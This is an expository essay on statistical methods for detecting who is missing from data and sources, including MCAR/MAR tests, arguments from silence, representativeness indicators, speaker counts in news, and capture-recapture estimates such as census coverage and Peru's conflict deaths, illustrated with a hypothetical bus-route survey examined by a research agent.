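Here nⱼ is the number of records in group j, ȳⱼ holds the group's averages on the items it answered, and μⱼ holds the estimated averages of the same items across all records. The matrix Sⱼ contains the variances and covariances of those items and puts the differences between ȳⱼ and μⱼ on a common scale. Under MCAR, d² approximately follows a chi-square distribution, so an improbably large value counts against MCAR.

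Li uses a fictional set of blood tests from 371 people, only 122 of whom have all four measurements. The MCAR test gives d² = 25.7, and a value at least that large would occur about 3% of the time if the data were missing completely at random (MCAR). After Li adjusts for weight, age and sex, chance would produce differences at least as large as those that remain 32% of the time. Li concludes that the gaps can reasonably be viewed as depending only on those characteristics. That seems too strong, because the same result could arise if the missing cholesterol readings were unusually high in a way that the other measurements didn't reflect.

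More seriously for an agent looking for omitted people, the test can examine respondents who skipped a question but not people who sent nothing back. Li's software drops any record in which every value is missing, so in the bus survey it would remove all 9,000 riders who never answered. The test also compares averages of quantities such as trips per week, and does not suit categorical answers such as "support" or "oppose".

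No test can catch every violation of the assumption that data are missing completely at random (MCAR). *Testing the Missing Completely at Random Assumption for Functional Data* (2025) points out that adding one to every unobserved value in MCAR data makes the data no longer MCAR but leaves the observed values unchanged. *Testing MCAR via covariances* (2025) acknowledges that its own test is expected to miss cases in which a variable's absence depends only on that variable.

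Berrett and Samworth (2022), in *Optimal nonparametric testing of Missing Completely At Random* (MCAR), showed that a test can detect a violation of MCAR exactly when the groups of observed answers could not all have come from one population. Suppose a survey has three questions and every rider answers two of them. Among riders who answered questions 1 and 3, the answers have a correlation of 0.71, and the same is true for questions 2 and 3. For questions 1 and 2, the correlation is −0.71. No single population can have all three correlations, because answers 1 and 2 could not both rise so closely with answer 3 while moving in opposite directions. The three groups of riders must therefore differ, so the data are not MCAR. If one population could have produced all the groups' answers, a test is no more likely to reject MCAR than it would be if the data really were MCAR.

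### Testing missingness at random

Whether data can be tested for being missing at random (MAR) depends on how MAR is defined. Mohan and Pearl note that Rubin's original condition, which concerns particular events, is untestable. They define MAR at the level of variables, requiring that among people with the same values on the fully recorded variables, which values are missing is unrelated to the values of the incomplete variables. They prove that data can refute this version if and only if at least two variables are partly missing.

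Suppose the city knows how each rider pays and also asks riders about their clinic visits by bus and their income. Some riders skip one question or the other. Among the cash riders who answered the clinic question, the city compares those who gave their income with those who didn't. Under variable-level MAR, clinic visits should follow the same distribution in both groups. If the riders who withheld their income make twice as many clinic visits, and the difference is too large to be chance, variable-level MAR is false.

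The reverse comparison, of incomes between riders who did and did not answer the clinic question, gives a second test. But no comparison can show whether riders withheld their income because of how much they earn, since that would require the missing incomes. As Mohan and Pearl put it, the tests can refute MAR but never verify it. The original bus survey cannot even be used to refute MAR, because the theorem requires two partly missing variables and the survey has only one, the rider's view of the cut.

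This is consistent with the proof by Molenberghs and colleagues that a MAR model always fits, because they use a weaker definition, under which the chance that a value is missing may depend on any answer the person did give. Suppose riders who make many clinic visits report those visits and then give up before the income question. Their giving up depends on an answer the city has, so the weaker version of MAR can hold. But if some other riders skipped the clinic question, it isn't complete for everyone, and variable-level MAR fails. A failed test therefore rules out variable-level MAR but not the weaker version.

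Bojinov, Pillai and Rubin (2017), in *Diagnosing missing always at random in multivariate data*, ran three tests of this kind on simulated data. The tests were correct 97 to 98% of the time on average with 1,000 records, but only 34 to 70% of the time with 100. In the simulations that violated the assumption, gaps in one variable depended on the values of other incomplete variables, never on its own value. The high success rates therefore don't extend to riders who withhold their income because it is low. Bojinov and colleagues also caution that a test can reject the assumption for another reason, such as riders who skip one question being more likely to skip the next. Distinguishing between these causes requires knowledge of the subject.

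Nabi and Bhattacharya (2022), in *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models*, show that Mohan and Pearl's general criterion for finding testable assumptions misses some. In one of their examples, a health database has gaps in both smoking status and bronchitis diagnoses, and an analyst wants to know whether the recording of smoking status depends on the diagnosis. Directly comparing how often smoking status is recorded for patients with and without bronchitis would mislead, because doctors may decide whom to test for bronchitis partly from a recorded smoking habit. If the analyst can estimate each patient's chance of being tested from the recorded data, giving more weight to tested patients who had a low chance makes the comparison valid.

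Nabi and Bhattacharya also describe models that no data can contradict. One of them assumes only that no variable directly affects whether its own value is missing. This is a problem for an agent because it cannot test that assumption against its sources, and one of the most likely reasons affected people are missing is that the harm itself keeps them from reporting it.

### When silence is evidence

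A research agent usually encounters missing information as a search that finds nothing, rather than as blank cells in a table. People draw conclusions from silence, often correctly. For example, someone who has heard nothing about a fire at the town hall can be fairly sure there wasn't one. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim in light of new evidence, shows when such conclusions are justified.

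Suppose the agent gives a 30% probability to the claim that the old route closure harmed cash riders, and that nobody reports harm that didn't occur. Let d be the chance that the agent would have found a report if the closure had harmed them. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of harm is:

P(harm | silence) = 0.3(1 − d) / (0.3(1 − d) + 0.7)

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 30% chance that its sources omit an affected party, and it searches for omitted parties and finds none. If d, the chance that the search would find an omitted party, is 90%, the probability of an omission falls to 0.03 / 0.73, or 4%, and the agent has good reason to stop worrying. If d is 5%, the probability falls only to 0.285 / 0.985, or 29%, so the agent has learned almost nothing from the search, even though the empty result looks the same.

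The agent can't learn d, the share of harmful cases that come to light, by examining more cases in which nobody complained. Suppose it studies 1,000 route closures and finds complaints about 15. Perhaps 300 closures did harm and 5% of those came to light, or perhaps only 17 did harm and about 90% came to light. The agent can learn only the product of the harm rate and d from the reports, just as it can learn only the number of cash supporters multiplied by how often they answer from the bus answers. Estimates of a hidden population from overlapping lists have a similar ambiguity.

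How much the agent can infer from silence depends on how many people would have been harmed and on whether their stories would reach it independently. If the closure had harmed 100 cash riders, and each rider's story had a separate 5% chance of reaching the agent, the chance of hearing from none of them would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Silence would then be strong evidence that no such harm had occurred. But if the stories all depend on the area's only clinic, and it never asks patients why they missed an appointment, none of the 100 stories may reach the agent. Similarly, if twenty websites repeat the same council press release, their silence counts as evidence only once.

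The philosopher Sanford Goldberg analysed this kind of everyday reasoning in his essay *If That Were True I Would Have Heard about It by Now* (2011). In his account, such a belief depends on how well other people cover the subject. Some source must be in a position to report on it and must reliably find out and pass on what happens. Enough time must have passed for the news to emerge. The person must be someone the news would reach, and must have heard nothing.

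The town hall fire easily meets these conditions, but the missed clinic appointments may meet almost none of them. No newspaper follows bus riders' medical care, the harm may take months to appear, and an agent that reads only English would miss a complaint in another language. An agent can therefore use Goldberg's conditions as a checklist before it relies on silence.

One objection to this account is that a person can't tell whether the conditions hold. Someone whose news sources ignore cash riders sees no complaints from them, and neither does someone whose sources would report every complaint but have none to report. If the belief is justified only when the coverage is good, only the second person's belief is justified, and neither person can tell which position they are in. A defender can reply that all reliance on others works this way, since nobody checks the reporters behind every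 news story. That reply is reasonable for ordinary life, but it helps less when the quality of the coverage is in doubt.

A second difficulty is that when sources cover one subject well, an agent is more likely to trust them on others. For example, an agent that has learned that its sources report almost every change to bus fares may wrongly expect them to report what happens to the riders as well.

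Timothy McGrew's *The Argument from Silence* (2014) examines how historians infer that an event didn't happen because a source doesn't mention it. McGrew puts the argument in Bayesian form and argues that its weak point is the probability that the source would have mentioned the event if it had occurred, which people tend to overestimate. For example, Pliny the Younger saw the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 and described it in two letters without naming Pompeii or Herculaneum, the towns it buried. McGrew concludes that an argument from silence should carry very little weight unless it meets a demanding standard.

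So strict a standard could discard useful evidence, because silence from many independent sources can be informative even when each source's silence is weak evidence. If ten unconnected sources each had a 5% chance of reporting the harm if it had occurred, their joint silence would lower the probability of the harm from 30% to about 20%, and the silence of fifty would lower it to about 3%. An agent also can't treat every unmentioned harm as a serious possibility, or it would never finish a report. McGrew's analysis is compatible with both points because it allows silence to count as evidence when the chance of a report is high enough. But it doesn't provide that chance, and if a historian or an agent guesses it, the conclusion will mostly reflect the guess.

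To estimate its chance of finding a harm online, the agent needs some harms that it knows about from another source. Suppose the clinic's paper files list 40 patients who missed appointments because of the closure, and the agent can find only two of those cases online. A detection rate of about 5% would then be a reasonable first guess for similar cases, though harms that never reached the clinic's files may be even harder to find.

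## Comparing who appears in the sources with who exists

An agent could use the clinic's files to check for missing harms, and it can use a frame, such as a census or a passenger count, to check for missing people. It compares each group's share of its sources with that group's share of the population, and a large difference is a sign of omission.

### Checking the bus survey against a passenger count

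The city first has to choose the population. It could count everyone who rides in a given week, everyone who lives near a stop, or every trip. If cash riders travel less often than account riders, they make up a smaller share of trips than of riders, so the choice affects the result. Suppose the city chooses the 10,000 people who ride in a week.

The city then needs a count of riders that doesn't depend on the survey or on whatever kept some riders out of it. Figures from the travel app wouldn't help, because cash riders are missing from the app too, and comparing the two would make the survey look almost perfect. Staff could get a better count by riding the buses and asking passengers how they pay. The city also has to sort its survey respondents into the same categories as the count, which is easy if the survey asked how they pay.

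| | Share of riders | Share of answers | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account riders | 70% | 95% | 0.70 / 0.95 = 0.74 |
| Cash riders | 30% | 5% | 0.30 / 0.05 = 6 |

Shlomo and Kim (2025), in *Quality indicators for representation in administrative data*, describe several ways to reduce such a comparison to one number. The simplest is the indicator of dissimilarity, which is half the sum of the differences in share:

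½ × (|0.95 − 0.70| + |0.05 − 0.30|) = 0.25

For the survey to match the count, a quarter of the answers would have to come from cash riders instead of account riders. Shlomo and Kim designed their checks for government records, which are not survey data. The same calculation would work for any documents in which an agent can count people by group.

The weights in the table correct the imbalance. Each cash rider's answer counts six times, and each account rider's counts about three-quarters of once:

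(0.95 × 0.74 × 60%) + (0.05 × 6 × 20%) = 42% + 6% = 48%

As before, the reweighted estimate is right only if the cash riders who answered are typical. It is also less precise, because 50 people now account for 30% of it. The margin of error grows from about 3 points to about 4, so the city can no longer say which side has the majority. If only five cash riders had answered, each would have represented 600 people.

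The city needs its invitation records to tell whether the shortfall comes from coverage error or nonresponse. Suppose it emailed the survey to 6,000 account riders and 300 cash riders. About 16% of the invited account riders and 17% of the invited cash riders answered, so the two groups were about equally willing to answer. But the city had invited 86% of all account riders and only 10% of all cash riders. The problem is therefore coverage, and paper forms on the bus would help more than reminders. If the city had instead invited every rider and received the same 1,000 answers, the problem would be nonresponse.

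### How uneven the response was

A higher survey response rate can go with a less balanced sample, although survey organizations have long used the rate as a sign of quality. *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response* (Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem, 2009) gives an example from a 1998 Dutch survey of living conditions. Interviewers visited people at home for a month, and 47.2% responded. In the second month they telephoned nonrespondents with a listed landline and revisited the others, which raised the response rate to 59.7%. Official registers showed that 12.1% of the original sample received a social allowance, compared with 10.5% of respondents after one month and 10.4% after two. The share of respondents with a parent born abroad fell from 12.9% to 12.5%, further from the true figure of 15%.

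Schouten and colleagues proposed the R-indicator to measure this kind of imbalance:

R = 1 − 2S

S is the standard deviation of people's probabilities of responding. If everyone is equally likely to respond, S is 0 and R is 1. S reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half the population always responds and half never does, and R is then 0. Nobody can observe an individual's probability, so analysts estimate it from response rates within groups.

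In the bus survey, the rates are 13.6% for account riders and 1.7% for cash riders, with an average of 10%:

S = √(0.7 × (0.136 − 0.10)² + 0.3 × (0.017 − 0.10)²) = 0.055

R = 1 − 2 × 0.055 = 0.89

The survey's R of 0.89 out of 1 seems good, even though one group was eight times as likely to answer as the other. R is high because hardly anyone answered, so all the response probabilities are close to zero and can't differ by much. If the city kept the survey open until 5,000 riders had answered in the same proportions, R would fall to 0.45, but the result would still be 58%.

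The coefficient of variation avoids this problem by dividing S by the average response rate. For the 1,000 answers it is 0.055 / 0.10, or about 0.55, and it is the same for the 5,000. Schouten and colleagues show that nonresponse can't shift an average by more than the coefficient of variation times the standard deviation of the answers. For the bus survey, that limit is 0.55 × 0.5, or about 27 points. The actual error is only 10 points because payment method only partly predicts a rider's opinion. The limit holds only if response rates don't also vary within the two payment groups.

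The two measures can also disagree in real surveys. Shlomo (2025), in *R-indicators for Assessing Representativeness for Survey and Non-survey Data*, reports results from a 2011 Dutch survey of crime victims, which had a response rate of 28.7% online and 67.9% face to face. The R-indicators were almost equal, at 0.806 online and 0.801 face to face, but the coefficients of variation were 0.368 and 0.160. An auditor who looked only at the R-indicator would have judged the two versions about equally balanced.

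Neither number shows which group is missing, so statisticians use partial R-indicators to identify it. A group's partial R-indicator is its response rate minus the average response rate, multiplied by the square root of its share of the population. The indicator is +0.030 for account riders and −0.046 for cash riders, and the negative value means that the survey under-represents cash riders.

### How far the omission moves the answer

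The R-indicator depends on who responded, and it can be low for a survey whose result happens to be right. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives an exact formula for the error in the result.

To apply it to the bus survey, we give each rider two numbers. I is 1 if the rider answered and 0 if not, and Y is 1 if the rider supports the cut and 0 if not. Since 580 riders both answered and support the cut, the average of I × Y across all 10,000 riders is 0.058. If answering were unrelated to opinion, that average would be about 0.10 × 0.48 = 0.048. The difference of 0.010 is the covariance of I and Y. Dividing it by the fraction of riders who answered, 0.10, gives the survey's error of 0.10, or ten percentage points.

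A covariance equals a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Making that substitution gives Meng's identity:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between inclusion and opinion, f is the fraction of the population in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion. For the bus survey:

0.067 × √(0.9 / 0.1) × 0.50 = 0.067 × 3 × 0.50 = 0.10

A correlation of 0.067 is much larger than a random sample would produce, although it would seem negligible in most research. With random sampling, the correlation is roughly 1/√N, where N is the population size, or about 0.01 for 10,000 riders.

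Meng uses the identity to work out how large a random sample would have the same typical error as the data in hand:

effective sample size ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ² = (0.1 / 0.9) / 0.067² ≈ 25

So the city's 1,000 answers are about as informative as 25 answers from a random sample. In a city a hundred times as large with the same response rates, 100,000 people would answer, and their answers would also be about as informative as 25 from a random sample.

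Meng estimated from a large survey of the 2016 US presidential election that the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it was about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

The identity's weakness as a detection method is that ρ can't be calculated from the survey data. Everyone in the data has I = 1, so I doesn't vary and can't be correlated with anything. The value 0.067 could be calculated here only because the hypothetical case includes the true figure of 48%. Meng suggests borrowing plausible values of ρ from earlier cases where the true figures became known, such as the state results of a past election. An agent could do this for a bus consultation if a city had once surveyed its riders online and then counted all their views, but the next survey might be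 skewed differently.

### Three surveys of vaccination

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* applies Meng's identity to three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, treating the CDC's count of adults with a first dose as the truth. The paper also compares the respondents' education with that of adults in a large census survey, which estimated that 39% of adults had at most a high school education.

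| Survey | Answers | At most high school, before weighting | At most high school, after weighting | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | About 250,000 a week | 19% | 21% | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 a wave | 14% | 39% | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | About 1,000 a wave | 35% | 39% | 4.2 points |

A week of Delphi-Facebook survey responses in April 2021 had an effective sample size below 10, meaning it was only as informative as a random sample of that size. By May, the Household Pulse survey had lost more than 99% of its effective sample size.

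Comparing Delphi-Facebook's respondents with the frame would have revealed a real problem. The survey's designers didn't weight by education, so people with at most a high school education remained at about half their true share. This mattered because they were also less likely to be vaccinated. In the Household Pulse survey, 39% of them had received a dose, compared with 67% of people with postgraduate education.

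The Household Pulse is more worrying for anyone who relies on frames. Its designers weighted the sample to match the population on education and race, yet the result was still 14 points off. Weighting guarantees that match, so it was not evidence of accuracy. An auditor can check accuracy only with variables that the designers did not use for weighting. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship and rural residence explain part of the remaining error, but neither of the large surveys recorded partisanship, and no undisputed population count of it exists.

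Recruitment seems to have mattered more than weighting. The Household Pulse could contact only the roughly 81% of households for which the Census Bureau had a mobile number or email address. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people without internet at home. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave by age and gender alone, as Delphi-Facebook did, its estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 points for Delphi-Facebook in the same period.

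The Axios-Ipsos survey's small size does not explain its accuracy, since two of three other small or medium-sized surveys the team examined missed the CDC's figure. The CDC's figure could also be wrong, so the team repeated its analysis assuming an error of up to 10%. An error of that size would be less than ten percentage points, too small to explain gaps of 14 and 17 points.

### Counting who speaks

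A research agent usually has articles and web pages instead of survey answers. It can still compare a group's share of the affected population with its share of the people mentioned in the texts and of the people quoted. Suppose the local press mentions 200 riders in its stories about the route, 40 of them cash riders, and quotes 100 riders, 5 of them cash riders. Cash riders make up 30% of all riders, but only 20% of those mentioned and 5% of those quoted. Reporters evidently knew about cash riders but rarely interviewed them, so the agent should look for other sources in which cash riders speak for themselves.

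Software can do this counting on a large scale. *The Gender Gap Tracker* (Torabi Asr, Mazraeh et al., 2021) describes a system that downloads the daily output of seven English-language Canadian news outlets. The system analyzes the grammar of each sentence to find reported speech, usually from a verb such as "said", and identifies the speaker. It then looks up the speaker's likely gender from their name. In about 613,000 articles from October 2018 to September 2020, women were 29% of the people quoted.

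The result can depend on whether the agent counts people or quotes. Torabi Asr and colleagues also listed the 100 men and 100 women whom the outlets quoted most each month. Over two years, the lists contained 731 different men with 140,156 quotes and 1,091 different women with 55,149. Torabi Asr and colleagues conclude that readers hear from more women but hear from men more often. The claim that readers hear from more women is doubtful because every monthly list had 100 of each by design, so the higher number of women shows only that the women on the lists changed more from month to month. The difference in quotes, which an agent counting only distinct names would miss, is more informative. The men averaged about 190 quotes each and the women about 50.

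People's roles in the texts also matter. *Who Makes the News?* (Macharia, Dueñas Guzmán and Molina, 2025) reports the full results of the Global Media Monitoring Project, in which volunteers in 94 countries coded 30,049 news stories from a single day. In print and broadcast news, women were 42% of the people who spoke from personal experience but 23% of the experts. Similarly, a collection of articles about the bus route could contain many cash riders describing their journeys and none assessing the city's proposal. If the agent's report gives more weight to expert opinion, counting speakers would overstate the cash riders' influence on the report.

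Averages across topics can hide gaps too. Women were 50% of the people in print and broadcast stories about gender-based violence but 15% of those in sports stories. *Gender Bias in the News* uses software to sort articles by topic and counts quotes from men and women separately for each topic. An agent should therefore count speakers in the documents that bear on its question rather than rely on a newspaper's overall record.

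### People missing from the frame and within its categories

Frames leave people out, as the Uruguayan census did, and these are often the same people the sources leave out. Suppose the staff on the buses miss 1,000 of the 3,000 cash riders because those riders travel before dawn. The frame then has 7,000 account riders and 2,000 cash riders, and reweighting to it gives (4,200 + 400) / 9,000, or 51% support. This is closer to the truth than 58%, but it still wrongly shows majority support.

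Official statisticians face the same difficulty. The UK's Office for National Statistics compared a dataset built from government records with the 2021 census in one local authority. It removed people in managed accommodation, such as hotels, from both datasets, so the comparison could not show whether the records omitted them. It also dropped 23% of the records because they lacked an entry for age, sex, ethnicity or type of housing. If incomplete records are more common for some groups, dropping them biases the comparison.

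On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, each of the four characteristics in the trial scored above 0.9 for similarity to the census, but the overall R-indicator was only 0.513. ONS knows of no recommended threshold for either measure, so an auditor could describe the same records as a close match or a poor one. The largest shortfall was in the "Other" ethnic group. ONS notes that this could come from its rules for choosing an ethnicity when a person's records conflict, so some people who seemed to be missing may have been in the data under another label.

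Broad categories can also hide an omission. Suppose 600 of the 3,000 cash riders speak little English and none of them answered the survey. Because the city compares riders only by payment method, the R-indicator stays at 0.89 and the reweighted result at 48%, whatever those 600 people think. Schouten and colleagues warn that the indicator captures only differences between the categories the analyst chose, and that nobody should report it without naming those categories.

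Finer categories help until the groups become too small to compare. Five yes-or-no characteristics divide 1,000 respondents into 32 groups of about 31 people on average, while ten divide them into 1,024 groups of about one. Small samples also tend to look more balanced than they are, because an analyst who keeps only statistically significant differences will find few of them. Schouten and colleagues point out that in the extreme case of a sample of ten, the analyst would find none and R would be 1.

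### Working out who people are

A survey can ask riders how they pay, but people who complain about a bus online may not mention it. If the agent guesses, its mistakes distort the comparison. Suppose it recognizes 60% of cash riders from their comments and mislabels 5% of account riders as cash riders. If 300 of 1,000 comments came from cash riders, matching their share of the population, the agent would count 180 + 35 = 215 and report a shortfall that doesn't exist. If only 50 came from cash riders, it would count 30 of them and about 48 account riders, so most of the comments it attributed to cash riders would be from account riders.

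Gender is one of the easier characteristics to infer because English names and pronouns often indicate it. No comparable clue exists for income, disability or immigration status. When Torabi Asr and colleagues checked the most-quoted people by hand, they found that the system had the wrong gender for only 0.1% of those people's quotes. But these were mostly prominent people whose gender is easy to look up, so the rate is weak evidence of how accurately the system would classify a passenger whom a reporter interviewed at a bus stop. The team acknowledges that inferring gender from names fails to account for many gender identities, and that it did not measure how much its tools favor traditional white Western names.

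These guesses also intrude on people's privacy. Someone who mentions a clinic visit in a complaint about a bus has not agreed to let an agent label them as ill. A record that names people as undocumented could do them serious harm if it leaked, even if the agent made it to check that its sources included them. Shlomo and Kim's method reduces part of this risk because it needs only totals from the census and doesn't match individuals between datasets, but the agent still has to know the group of each person in its own sources. It could keep only the totals and delete the individual labels. It could also use only what people say about themselves, but it would then undercount those who have reason not to say who they are.

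### What share a group should have

The comparison needs a benchmark, and population share is only one option. UN Women's *Half the world only a quarter of the news* (2025) compares women's share of the news with their half of the world's population. Torabi Asr and colleagues also think women's share should be about half, but note that 71% of Canada's members of parliament were men, so political news would quote more men even if reporters treated everyone alike. Among the politicians on their monthly lists, men supplied 78% of the quotes. Parliament's makeup could explain most of that imbalance, though the lists also include foreign politicians such as Donald Trump, the most-quoted person overall.

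The right target depends on what the agent wants to find out. Parliament's makeup is a reasonable target for judging whether reporters overlook the women who hold office, but it would be a poor one for judging whether the news covers a law's effects on women, because it builds the existing imbalance into the standard. Macharia and colleagues estimate that real-world inequality does not explain 65 to 75% of gender inequality in the media. This suggests that newsrooms add to the imbalance, but the unexplained share can also include measurement error.

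Some surveys deliberately depart from population shares. Shlomo describes a 2021 UK survey of ethnic and religious inequality whose organizers collected population counts and also set a quota for each ethnic group. They monitored responses daily and directed recruitment toward groups that were falling behind. In the final sample, Pakistani respondents were under-represented relative to the population but over-represented relative to the quotas. Bangladeshi respondents matched their population share but fell short of their quota.

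A small group that stands to lose a great deal may need far more than its proportional share of the sample. If 50 of the 10,000 bus riders use wheelchairs, a proportional survey of 1,000 riders would include five. The survey would pass every check against the frame, but those five might all live near the only stop on the replacement route that has a ramp, so the survey could miss the access problems the other 45 would face.

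## Estimating the unseen from overlap between sources

Sometimes no frame exists. Suppose nobody counted the passengers on the route that closed two years ago. If the agent has two lists of names, it can use the number of people who appear on both to estimate how many of the route's cash riders its sources have missed. This method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked animals turn up in the next. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (Das, Kennedy and Jewell, 2021) reports that John Graunt used the method in the 1600s to estimate how widespread plague was in England.

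### Two lists of cash riders

Suppose a charity's list names 300 cash riders who used the old route, and a clinic's list names 200. Sixty people are on both lists, so together the lists name 440 different people. The charity reached 60 of the clinic's 200, or 30%. If it reached the same share of all cash riders, then its 300 names are 30% of the total:

estimated total = (300 × 200) / 60 = 1,000

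That leaves an estimated 560 cash riders on neither list. The agent has no information about any individual rider in this group.

*How many Peruvians have died* (Ball, Asher and colleagues, 2003) derives this formula and lists its assumptions. Nobody can appear twice on the same list, and whoever compares the lists has to match names correctly. If the agent failed to recognize 20 of the 60 shared people because the charity recorded nicknames, the estimate would rise to (300 × 200) / 40 = 1,500. The population also has to stay the same while the two organizations compile their lists. Everyone should have the same chance of appearing on a given list, and being on one list should not change a person's chance of being on the other.

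The last two conditions often fail together. Das and colleagues give an example with two equally large regions. People in region A have a 90% chance of being on list 1 and a 10% chance of being on list 2, and in region B the chances are reversed. With 1,000 people in each region, each list would have about 1,000 names, but only about 180 people would be on both. The formula would give 1,000 × 1,000 / 180, or about 5,600 people, instead of the actual 2,000. An agent with data on where people live can correct this particular error by applying the formula to each region separately, which gives the correct 1,000 each time (900 × 100 / 90).

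### The same lists, twice the people

Suppose the clinic refers some of its patients to the charity. People on one list are then more likely to be on the other, so the 60 shared names make the charity's reach across the whole population look larger than it is.

Statisticians measure this dependence with an odds ratio. The odds of being on the charity's list are the number of people on it divided by the number who are not. Among the clinic's patients, the odds are 60 to 140. An odds ratio of 3 means that these odds are three times the odds among everyone else.

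| | Independent lists | Odds ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 60 | 60 |
| Only on the charity's list | 240 | 240 |
| Only on the clinic's list | 140 | 140 |
| On neither list | 560 | 1,680 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2,120 |
| Share of the clinic's patients whom the charity reached | 30% | 30% |
| Share of everyone else whom the charity reached | 30% | 12.5% |

The first three rows contain everything the agent can observe, and they are identical. The number on neither list is 560 times the odds ratio, so the estimate can be almost anything unless the ratio is known.

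Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that this holds for any number of lists. People on no list are missing data, and, as with views that are missing not at random (MNAR), models that fit the observed records equally well can imply very different totals. A third list lets an analyst estimate the dependence between each pair of lists, but only by assuming, for example, that the odds ratio between lists 1 and 2 is the same for people on list 3 as for people not on it. The second of those odds ratios includes the people on no list, whom nobody recorded. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues conclude that an analyst who can't justify an identifying assumption from knowledge of the case should give no estimate.

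They show how much the choice of assumption matters using four lists of civilians killed in the Kosovo war in 1999, which together contain 4,400 deaths. They first assumed that the lists from the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch were independent, because the two organizations interviewed refugees in similar places and made no obvious effort to seek out or avoid each other's witnesses. This gave an estimate of 9,691 deaths. An earlier analysis had used a different assumption, about how the dependence between some lists varies with whether a death appears on the others. Under that assumption, the same lists give an estimate of 16,941.

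Even the better-supported assumption may be slightly wrong. Human Rights Watch chose where to interview people partly based on reports of abuses, so a death on its list may have been more likely to appear on the other list. If that raised the odds by about 43%, the estimate would be 12,942.

The no-estimate rule is strict, but an agent looking for omissions may not need an exact total. If the agent can show that referrals between the clinic and the charity make the lists overlap more than they would by chance, and that nothing else reduces the overlap, then the odds ratio is at least 1. The 560 is then roughly a minimum, subject to sampling error, which is enough to show that the lists leave out more cash riders than they include. But to rule out a pattern like the two regions, the agent has to know how each organization found people, and it can't learn that from the names alone.

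### People on no list and sources that copy

Suppose another 600 cash riders who speak little English used the old route, and neither organization has an interpreter. The true total would be 1,600, but the lists would still have 300 and 200 names with 60 in common, so the estimate would still be 1,000. Capture-recapture estimates how many people the lists could have included but happened not to. A group that neither organization can reach does not affect the overlap, and a third list from another organization without an interpreter would not reveal it either.

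People who are merely hard to reach cause a milder version of the same error. Someone with no phone or fixed address is likely to be missing from both lists for the same reason. The overlap then comes mostly from people both organizations find easily, which makes the lists seem more complete than they are.

Copying has the same effect. Suppose the charity gives the clinic 100 names that the clinic didn't have. The clinic's list grows to 300 and the overlap to 160, so the estimate falls to (300 × 300) / 160, or about 563. The lists still name the same 440 people, but the estimated number missing drops from 560 to about 120. If every name on the clinic's list came from the charity, the estimate would equal the charity's 300 and nobody would seem to be missing.

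An agent that compares web pages has to count rewrites of one press release as a single source, or their near-perfect agreement will look like complete coverage.

Sources can also avoid repeating each other. A reporter who wants fresh stories may skip people who have already spoken to another newspaper, and a search tool may remove pages that resemble earlier results. Both reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high.

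### A second count after the US census

The US Census Bureau uses capture-recapture to check the coverage of its own census. The bureau's *Detailed Coverage Estimates for the 2020 Census Released Today* (2022) describes how it interviewed a separate sample of households after the 2020 census and matched their answers to the census records. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) calls this method dual-system estimation. The second list comes from a survey that the bureau designed for this purpose, so a household's chance of being selected is much better understood than a person's chance of appearing on a charity's or a clinic's list.

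The Census Bureau (2022) estimated a national undercount of 0.24%, too small to distinguish from zero, but the errors for particular groups were larger.

| Group | Estimated net error |
|---|---|
| American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations | 5.64% undercount |
| Hispanic or Latino people | 4.99% undercount |
| Black or African American people | 3.30% undercount |
| Children under five | 2.79% undercount |
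| Renters | 1.48% undercount |
| Homeowners | 0.43% overcount |
| Non-Hispanic White people | 1.64% overcount |
| Asian people | 2.62% overcount |

These are net figures, in which people counted twice or by mistake cancel out people who were missed. The survey also estimated 18.8 million omissions, or people the census did not count correctly, although the bureau had accounted for some of them by filling in records for households it could not reach. An auditor who looked only at the national total would have noticed almost none of these errors.

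Many of the errors are also predictable. The Congressional Research Service's *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census* lists groups that the census persistently undercounted from 1990 to 2020, including Black and Hispanic people, young children and renters. An agent that uses the census as a frame can expect its benchmark for these groups to be somewhat low. The census is still useful for checking many other sources, because an error of 3 to 5% is small compared with their gaps.

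The survey excludes remote parts of Alaska and people in group quarters such as nursing homes and college dormitories. It also seems to miss some of the same children as the census. A separate estimate, built mainly from records such as birth and death certificates, put the undercount of children under five at 5.4%, nearly twice the survey's figure. Few young children live in group quarters, so the slight difference in the populations covered probably doesn't explain the gap. More likely, some parents who leave a baby off the census form also don't mention the baby to an interviewer, so the child is missing from both lists and appears only in records such as birth certificates.

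### Deaths in Peru

Between 1980 and 2000, Peru's government fought a Maoist guerrilla movement called the Shining Path. A truth commission later collected thousands of testimonies about the conflict. Its analysts matched the victims in the testimonies against records from the public ombudsman, the Red Cross and human rights organizations, and found 24,692 different people who had been killed or had disappeared. Ball and colleagues estimated from the overlaps between these sources that the true number was 69,280, with a 95% confidence interval from 61,007 to 77,552. Earlier public figures had ranged from 23,000 to 35,000.

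Ball and colleagues suggest that so many deaths went unrecorded because some witnesses lived in remote regions or feared reprisals, and some victims left no living witnesses. Most of those affected were poor people in the countryside, far from the centres of power where the earlier figures came from.

The lists were far from independent. Human rights organizations had concentrated on abuses by the state, and 95% of the documented deaths attributed to the Shining Path appeared only in the commission's own records. With so little overlap, the analysts could not directly estimate deaths caused by the Shining Path in most regions. Instead, they estimated the combined number of people killed by the state and the Shining Path, then subtracted their estimate for the state alone. This gave an estimate of 31,331 deaths caused by the Shining Path.

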